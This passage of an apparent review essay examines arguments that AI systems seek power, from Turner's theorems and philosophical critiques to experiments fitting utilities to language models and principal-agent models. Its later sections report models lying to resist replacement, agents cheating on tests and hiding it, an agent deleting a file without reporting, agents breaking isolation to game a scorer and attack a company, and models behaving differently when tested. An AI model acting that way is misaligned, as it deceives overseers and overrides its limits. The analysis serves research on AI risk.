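
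Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could expect from there, taken over all the reward functions it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward the best policy can collect starting from *s*, and γ is the discount rate, which is between 0 and 1 and higher for more patient agents. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so being off has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4.

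The theorem doesn't require random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to being switched off in 6 of them and to something behind the right button in the other 18. "Most" in the theorem means that, of all the ways to reassign the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

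The general result concerns Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite number of states and actions, where the current state and action fix the probability of each next state. It assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, so that only the states it keeps visiting count. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could settle into. The theorem has two conditions:

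- *D* must contain a copy of *D*′, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns *D*′ into part of *D*.
- The patterns in *D* and *D*′ must share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best.

Then, for most reward functions in the sense above, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in *D* as in *D*′. If *D* also includes an extra pattern that is uniquely best under some reward function, the same claim with *D* and *D*′ swapped is false.

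Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When a ghost is immediately to the player's left, moving left leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

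The two-button example depends on the machine being patient. A machine that maximizes only the reward of its next state chooses between being off and standing at the junction. If those two rewards come from the same distribution, each button is best half the time. Turner and colleagues have a related result for every discount rate, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. They also show that optimal agents don't always tend to seek power, as they define it. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal only a third of the time.

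They conjectured, but didn't prove, that very patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others, and that their results did not prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained systems are rarely optimal, which affects both how they behave and what it means for them to have power. Turner and colleagues point out that although some policy has a person buy the winning lottery ticket, it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They also describe an environment in which the state with the most options is a poor choice for a machine that will never learn how to use them. They still expected their main conclusions to carry over to trained systems, since reinforcement learning is designed to push policies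 toward the optimum.

The way the theorem counts goals is a bigger problem. It gives the 24 orders in the example equal weight, as though a developer had picked the rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some orders may be likelier than others, and later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A developer who rewards a machine for switching itself off on request is deliberately choosing one of the 6 unusual orders, and the fact that there are 18 others doesn't make her likely to fail.

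Training might fail to prevent power-seeking because it checks behaviour only in the situations that come up. Several goals could produce the same good behaviour in those situations but different behaviour in new ones. If nothing in training distinguishes between these goals, it becomes more reasonable to estimate the chance of power-seeking by counting how many of them lead to it. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied power-seeking in trained agents in a 2023 paper. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes this line of work as showing that power-seeking can remain likely without perfectly optimal policies, "under simplifying assumptions". Any such result depends on which goals training tends to produce, and counting goals isn't enough to determine that.

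Turner came to doubt that the reward function was the right thing to count. In 2022 he argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people were confusing the reward used to train a system with the system's goal. Suppose a developer rewards a robot whenever it eats pizza. Turner calls the robot a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose the reward over the pizza when it could have only one. He didn't expect training to produce such a robot. Training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, which might leave the robot with the goal of getting pizza or going to the kitchen, or with just a collection of habits.

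If he is right, a theorem about what would maximize most reward functions doesn't directly describe what trained systems will do. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Critics objected that even those methods can produce a system with an internal procedure that pursues reward. That seems possible, but the power-seeking theorem gives no evidence for or against it, because it is a claim about what training produces.

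In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the mathematics to a wider class of decision-makers, including some that aren't optimal. They speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond anything they proved. Turner later complained on the LessWrong forum that people were wrongly citing his results as though they covered trained systems.

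*Institutional AI* (2026) continues the practice, citing the theorem under the heading "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals". The citing sentence correctly limits the result to optimal policies and certain symmetries, but the heading omits these conditions. Writers drop the conditions of economic models in much the same way.

### What an agent with random desires would do

Some philosophers have accepted the assumption of random goals and asked what follows from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. She is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, and we can't infer how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes the others. Gallow then looks for choices she is more likely to make than chance alone would suggest.

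Gallow begins by distinguishing two claims that are easy to confuse, that power would be useful to Sia and that pursuing it would be worth what she would have to give up. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, a detour to acquire resources would only delay her.

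Gallow finds that Sia, a hypothetical agent with random desires, is equally likely to prefer either option in a single choice between two, whatever the options are. With three or more, she tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. A coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their values to her, so its value is less likely to be extreme than that of a certain outcome. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of the coin toss's value is about 30% smaller. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, so it is more often a certain outcome than a coin toss. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the most predictable of three options is best 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%.

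He also finds that Sia tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes instead of a single outcome. If her liking for each of the three outcomes comes from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025).

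For the same reason, Sia prefers choices that lead to more choices, as in the example with two buttons. Gallow and Turner agree on this arithmetic but differ over what it implies about survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same offer again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Keeping options open in this sense can therefore be very dangerous for her. It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would give her more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

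Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means for something to promote a goal.

Thorstad challenges the counting by replacing the off state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can move between but never leave. In the two-button example, nine dream states that the machine could stay in would give the left side nine of the twelve end states, and the same reasoning would predict that the machine goes to Dreamland three times in four. One could reply that a sensible machine would see little difference between dreaming and being off. Thorstad sympathizes, but that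 reply relies on assumptions about what the machine values, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary. If the machine really would go to Dreamland, designers would have an easy way to make it safe.

I find the first half of this dilemma more damaging than the second, but neither depends on whether anyone could build Dreamland.

 The prediction changes with the way a modeller divides the world into states, and nothing in the mathematics picks out the right division.

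Moral choices raise the same problem. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Three of the four options are wrong, and most ways of reassigning the options' moral values would favor one of those three over helping, but nobody concludes that a fairly decent person will probably attack her.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that the argument for catastrophe, which he takes from a report by Joe Carlsmith, requires far more than an AI that finds power useful. The AI would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

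Thorstad doubts that flawed training will produce anything so extreme. He grants that an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to hoard the keys, but the agent was a very simple system. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer is good evidence that the model understands why this would be wrong, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when pursuing its own goal, because an agent can understand a moral objection without acting on it.

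Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He agrees with Gallow and Thorstad that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof, and objects that the earlier theorems assume particular kinds of goals and environments. In his model, an agent faces decision trees that end in a finite set of outcomes, and it maximizes the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. He assumes expected utility maximization without accepting the usual coherence arguments for it.

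Tarsney finds that power, suitably defined, is a convergent goal in this model, but that it often fails to rank an agent's options. Someone choosing between owning a newspaper and owning a mine can't tell which brings more power without knowing what she wants to do with it. In such cases, instrumental convergence doesn't predict which option the agent will choose.

Instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that let an agent bring about any outcome would be at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's utility function, because the agent could always choose its favourite outcome. This makes the argument most relevant to the powerful systems that worry people most. However, Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole case for catastrophe, and thinks it unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies from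 AI agents will be hard.

Even absolute power may not get an agent everything it wants if it cares how an outcome comes about. Gallow allows for such desires, as when the hypothetical agent Sia would rather not interrupt her calculations to seize anything. An AI that took over the world could give people almost any future they might have chosen, except one in which it had never taken over.

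## What measurements of language models show about coherent goals

Ngo objected that talk of an AI becoming more coherent is unclear until someone can say what its preferences are. Language models made it possible to look for them, because a researcher can ask a model the same question many times in fresh sessions, where it doesn't remember its earlier answers. Since 2025, such experiments have shown that the choices of large models fit a utility function surprisingly well, but they have given much less evidence that this function guides what the models do.

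### Hundreds of outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models of very different sizes. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each description. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each description half the time, which counts as indifference.

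Researchers tested for circular preferences by taking sets of three descriptions and calculating how likely a model was to prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

They then fitted a utility function. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the function gives each outcome a bell curve of values, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks X over Y is

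*P*(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y))),

where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If X's mean is one unit above Y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick X 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues checked the fitted numbers against answers they had held back, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. This held for gambles with stated odds, such as a 50% chance of $100, and for gambles on events whose odds the model had to estimate, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

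Some of the preferences were alarming. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which resembles Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would try to protect their utility functions. But most of the larger models also gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI would gain power by force. Mazeika and colleagues add that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

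Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. This is thin evidence, because naming a painting to save from a hypothetical fire is still answering a question about preferences.

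The consistency could also come from training data, because human writing is full of judgements about which events are better than others. A model that had learned these judgements well could rank outcomes consistently without having any of them as a goal. Utilities became more alike as models got larger, even across developers, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping pretraining data. They reject the idea that models merely parrot their training data, and they point out that a simple statistical model can predict the utilities from a language model's internal activity. This is good evidence that the ranking exists inside the model, but the ranking could exist there without affecting what the model does.

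### How far the consistency extends

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. Every model reliably preferred a portfolio that offered a higher return at lower risk. Transitivity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four models.

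The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster changed something irrelevant. Given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one position on the list, which does no harm because the portfolios are the same. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one already on offer changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two to the other. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 means the addition made no difference. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, and that this instability affects its choices only when two options are nearly equal in value.

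Many recent models can reason in a written chain of thought before they answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, with and without this reasoning. Models followed the axioms more closely when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, they often failed even basic requirements, and Tak and colleagues consider it unjustified to use such models in economic settings at all.

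Qwen3-4B, the small open model studied most closely, was asked to choose between a certain sum and a gamble. When it could reason first, it nearly always took the option with the higher expected payoff. A 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so a model following this rule would take it over a guaranteed $5. People usually demand more than a higher average payoff to give up a sure thing, so on this task the model was closer to *homo economicus* than people are.

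The model also behaved in ways that neither people nor ideal maximizers do. Its selling price for an object it owned was lower than its buying price for the same object, the reverse of the usual human pattern. An agent that sells a mug for $8 and buys it back for $10 loses $2 each time, so a trader could drain its money as easily as that of someone with circular preferences. Prompts could also overturn the model's attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues prompted models to imagine feeling mildly afraid, the models never gambled.

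One of their transcripts shows how little a choice may reveal. They asked Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger model, whether it preferred $20 or $30. Its reasoning included statements that it has no personal preferences and can't receive money, a question about what the user was expecting, and a decision to say that it was indifferent. It then answered $30. An experimenter who saw only the answer would record a sensible preference for more money.

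*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews a wider set of tests, also with mixed results. When researchers gave GPT-3.5 a budget to divide between two goods, it scored above 0.997 on a measure where 1 is perfect consistency. Andrews notes that these tests used relatively few budgets and that richer settings might expose more contradictions. Other researchers found that assigning a model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. Forecasting models gave inconsistent probabilities for related events, even after extended reasoning.

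The effect of roles and moods makes it hard to infer a single utility function from a model's answers. A maximizer has the same utility function whatever mood the questioner suggests. A function that also covered the prompt could describe a model that prefers to gamble when it is calm and not when it is frightened, but this is Shah's construction again, and it would fit any behaviour.

### Offering a model what it prefers

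If a man says he would love to visit Japan, his employer can test whether he means it by offering him a trip there for good work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a similar test on seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini.

They started by repeating the forced-choice experiment. The outcomes were either political policies or numbers of lives saved among followers of a particular religion, citizens of a particular country or members of an animal species. For each model and each type of outcome, they fitted a utility function to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, so these models' preferences were highly coherent.

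Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese text into English. In the prompt, they described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt, and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the work produced under the two versions, in both orders, without knowing which outcome went with which piece. The researchers collected 8,400 such comparisons.

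Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility didn't change the result, and models produced no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than with nothing at stake.

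This could have happened because the judges were poor or because the models were already performing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman tested both explanations by adding a plain request for effort, which stressed the importance of the competition and how well the model needed to perform. Work done with the request beat work done without it 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

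When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. This partly answers the objection that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. They do respond to the promised consequence, at least when their training has probably taught them to avoid it.

A better objection is that quality of work is a poor test of whether a model has preferences. A conscientious doctor takes as much care with patients she dislikes as with those she likes, so the quality of her care doesn't show whether she has likes and dislikes. Developers train models to do good work for whoever asks, so models' other preferences may have little effect on how well they work. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues that fits this explanation. In it, models' preferences predicted which charities they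 recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that these models maximize the utilities researchers fitted to them. A maximizer would write a better essay whenever doing so made a preferred outcome more likely, just as the chess robot would seize more computing power to play better chess. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest frontier models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that more capable models might behave differently.

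There are also signs that models' behaviour in games differs from their stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' behaviour in the last round of several games with predictions from preferences fitted only to their answers. A player in the last round has no future moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a mismatch. The most consistent mismatch concerned the models' preference for winning money for themselves, which is the preference that matters most in economists' models.

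### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A model that pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether AI systems fail like maximizers with bad goals or like people who are disorganised. They had a model attempt the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

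Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average answer is 13, which is 3 too high, so the squared bias is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 9 + 4 = 13, and the error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31%.

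Now suppose a better model answers 9 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average is 11, so its squared bias is 1, but its variance is still 4. The total error falls from 13 to 5, while the error-incoherence rises to 4/5, or 80%. The answers are as scattered as before, but scatter makes up more of the total error because most of the consistent error is gone.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

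On all these tasks, errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Difficulty explains part of this, since harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were considerably more erratic than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more erratic on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. They took this to mean that the networks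 learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. In the example above, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1. An AI working in the world often can't do this, because it can't repeat and average actions such as sending an email. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a bad goal.

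That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. The measure compares a model's answers with the benchmark's right answer, not with any goal the model may have. Suppose a saboteur always makes a program fail exactly one of its ten tests, chosen at random so that nobody notices a pattern. Each test fails a tenth of the time, which gives a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. The saboteur's error-incoherence is therefore 90%, even though it has consistently pursued one goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has an error-incoherence of 0, though it probably has no goal beyond answering the question.

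Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks were well specified, so models had little reason to learn the wrong one. They concede that they would expect consistent error to dominate if developers trained a capable model on a badly specified objective, because greater capability would remove other kinds of error. Many arguments about AI risk concern this case. The experiment is more informative about long tasks with sound objectives, but the models it tested are more than a year old, and newer ones often finish tasks that those models would have failed.

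### Cheating and other persistent misbehaviour

Other researchers tested directly for unwanted behaviour. In some tests, a model learned that its operators planned to replace it or alter its goals, and several models then lied or tried to interfere. These tests show that a model can pursue an unwanted aim through several steps. However, researchers usually designed the scenarios to create a conflict, so the tests provide little evidence of how often models do this in ordinary use.

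Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models cheated on a set of cybersecurity tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and that most did not admit it when asked. No prompt told the models to cheat. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It used another language model to search the records for cheating, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

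How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

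The strongest models on the list cheated least, so these numbers don't support the simple claim that more capable systems pursue unwanted aims more often. One model cheated nearly eight times as often as another from the same company, so training evidently matters a great deal. Weaker models may also cheat more because they can complete fewer tasks honestly.

Cheating is still some evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because a model that can't pass a test one way and finds another way is acting in order to pass. This goal differs from the ones that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to survey answers. It comes from the task, or from training that rewarded success at similar tasks, and is unrelated to parrots or the nationality of people in danger.

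In July 2026, OpenAI was running a large number of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group carried out partly on OpenAI's premises. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others. About 700 later joined a days-long attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR thinks the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

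The agents' behavior is hard to describe as a hot mess, since they kept up a joint project for days and some put it ahead of their own scores. A simple wish to pass the test would not fully explain why they put the project first.

Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, although a power-seeking agent of the kind Omohundro described would have good reason to try. This may reflect a lack of ability as much as a lack of motive. METR judges that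 the agents were far from able to set up a copy of themselves that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements become harder to interpret if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 20% of all others. If it recognises 95% of a laboratory's tests, the laboratory will measure a cheating rate of about 2%, but the rate in customers' work, which doesn't look like a test, will be close to 20%.

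In the transcript about $20 and $30 that Tak and colleagues published, Qwen3-8B's reasoning mentioned more than once that the user might be testing it. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. But its answer contradicted the conclusion of its reasoning, so researchers can't rely on a model's reasoning to reveal whether such a suspicion changed its behavior. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine how auditing and monitoring may become harder more generally.

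A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. If a scenario resembles a film about a rogue computer, a model trained on human writing may act like that computer, even if it would never do so in an office. A researcher who sees a model lie in such a scenario can't be sure whether the lie reveals a hidden goal or is part of a story the scenario prompted. The attack on Hugging Face partly avoids this problem because the company was real, although the agents knew that a benchmark was scoring them.

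Preference questionnaires have the same weakness. A model could easily recognise the format, since few real situations require anyone to choose between 60 giant pandas and a change in tax policy by typing one letter. Its answers might then reflect what it has learned about such questionnaires.

### How closely present systems resemble the maximizer

Of the assumptions in the maximizer picture, consistent choice fits language models best, at least while the prompt stays the same. Omohundro also assumed that a system would act to bring about whatever it ranked highest. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes but showed no detectable tendency to act on the ranking. Present systems seem to pursue their current task, which makes them more like Bales's agent whose goal is to win this afternoon's game of chess than the one whose goal is to win as many games as possible forever.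 The smaller goal isn't necessarily safe, though. In July, hundreds of agents attacked a company with little more than a benchmark at stake.

The evidence on persistence is harder to reconcile. Single models from 2025 became more erratic as their tasks got longer, but a large group of agents in 2026 kept working on one project for days. Those agents were newer, and they could check one another's work and share what they had learned. Hägele and colleagues expected such error correction to make behaviour steadier, so a group may resemble a maximizer more closely than any of its members does.

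Developers may also deliberately make models behave more like coherent utility maximisers. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to follow two utility functions that they had written, one nearly indifferent to risk and the other more cautious, and its choices closely matched both. Andrews proposes a more general method, which would measure how badly a model's answers violate the axioms and penalise the violations during training. Omohundro had expected AI systems to remove their own inconsistencies, but under this proposal developers would remove them, because a model that contradicts itself gives poor advice and is easy to exploit. Andrews is clear that the method would not choose the model's goals. A perfectly coherent model would incur no penalty even if its utility function were terrible.

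## Models of delegation, imperfect objectives and shutdown

Like an employer who hires someone, a developer who trains a model to do a job can't watch everything it does or write down everything she wants. Economists have long studied the employer's situation as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have different interests or better information. Robin Hanson used their results to question whether delegating to AI could end in disaster. AI researchers built related models that suggested it could, and a prediction from one of them fits later experiments well.

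### How much an agent can gain

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes moral hazard, where the principal can't see what the agent does, from adverse selection, where she can't fully judge the agent's abilities before hiring him.

In a simple example of moral hazard, a shop makes $100,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 80% if the manager works hard and 40% if he doesn't, and he needs $10,000 to make up for the effort of working hard. If the owner could see his effort, she could pay him $10,000 for it and keep $70,000 on average. But she sees only the profit, so she offers a bonus for a good year. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25,000 to be worth the effort. With that bonus, he earns 80% × $25,000 = $20,000 on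 average, which is $10,000 more than he needs to make up for the effort.

Economists call this extra $10,000 an agency rent. The rent is limited because the owner chooses the contract. She keeps $60,000 on average, and if the bonus had to be so large that she kept less than $40,000, she would do better to offer none and let the manager slack. A manager with savings might get no rent, because the owner could sell him the year's profits in advance for $70,000.

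Hanson used this literature against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described two ways that people might lose control to AI. In one, AI systems get steadily better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit, at the expense of what people really want. In the other, some systems seek influence for themselves and eventually seize it. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones.

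The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that agents' gains stay modest only where institutions punish betrayal. He cited Edward V of England, who was twelve when his uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took his throne. Adult rulers lost their thrones too, so the example doesn't show that a cleverer adviser is more dangerous, but it does show that Hanson's argument depends on such institutions.

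In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the dispute and consulted several economists. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents. AI systems might earn ordinary ones, accumulate resources and later come into conflict with people. Economists can use agency theory to estimate how much an employee can extract from his employer, but not to predict whether he will use the money to attack her.

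Carlier and Davidson found a larger gap when they considered the older story of a superintelligence that pursues a badly chosen goal. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, but the story depends on an action the principal never thought of. They cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

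The shop illustrates the same problem. Suppose the manager can secretly borrow against the building and record the loan as profit. He collects the $25,000 bonus for certain, without any effort. His gain is still small, but the owner may lose the building. If she has never thought of this trick, she will offer the same bonus as before. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such a model is easy to write, and that economists may have seen little reason to study it because its conclusion is so immediate. He warned against reading the literature as proof that such things can't happen.

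In their review, Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They noted that most models assume a court will enforce the contract, and that small changes to a model can alter its result. They still thought new agency models could help estimate how much AI systems might gain in rents. Rents should be higher for complex tasks, which are hard to monitor, and lower when AIs that can be copied cheaply compete with each other.

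In the comments on the review, Hanson replied that people complain about unrealistic assumptions in every kind of economic theory. He argued that real workplaces are full of actions employers didn't foresee, so economists would have had every reason to include such actions if models without them missed much of what goes wrong. When Davidson said that such models taught little because their conclusions were obvious, Hanson pointed out that supply and demand is simple too. He also denied having called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, saying he had claimed only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has to argue for that view.

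Hanson is right that a theory can be useful even if its results depend on its assumptions. But he also claimed that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent don't show huge extra rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he picked out three papers, none of which had that combination. The literature therefore provides little evidence either way about an agent far more capable than its principal.

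Researchers can now at least test whether AI agents respond to incentives as the theory predicts. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models a choice between a sure reward of 0.35 and paying a cost *k* to uncover a hazard that threatened a partner. Uncovering it earned the team 1 point, of which the model received a share α. A model that cared only about its own payoff would pay when

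α > 0.35 + *k*.

At a cost of 0.10, it would need a share of more than 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when its share was just above the threshold and never paid when it was just below. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it could identify the more profitable choice every time. But in a version of the game without scripted partners, Fable 5 almost stopped paying once the cost reached 0.15. Agency theory therefore predicts some models' choices very well, but a developer can't assume that it will predict another model's. The payoffs were also only numbers in a prompt, so following them may be closer to obeying an instruction than to wanting a reward.

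### Objectives that leave something out

A human employee arrives with interests of his own, whereas an AI system gets its objective from its developers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a conflict still arises with AI systems because developers can't fully specify what they want. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the same targets without finishing the race.

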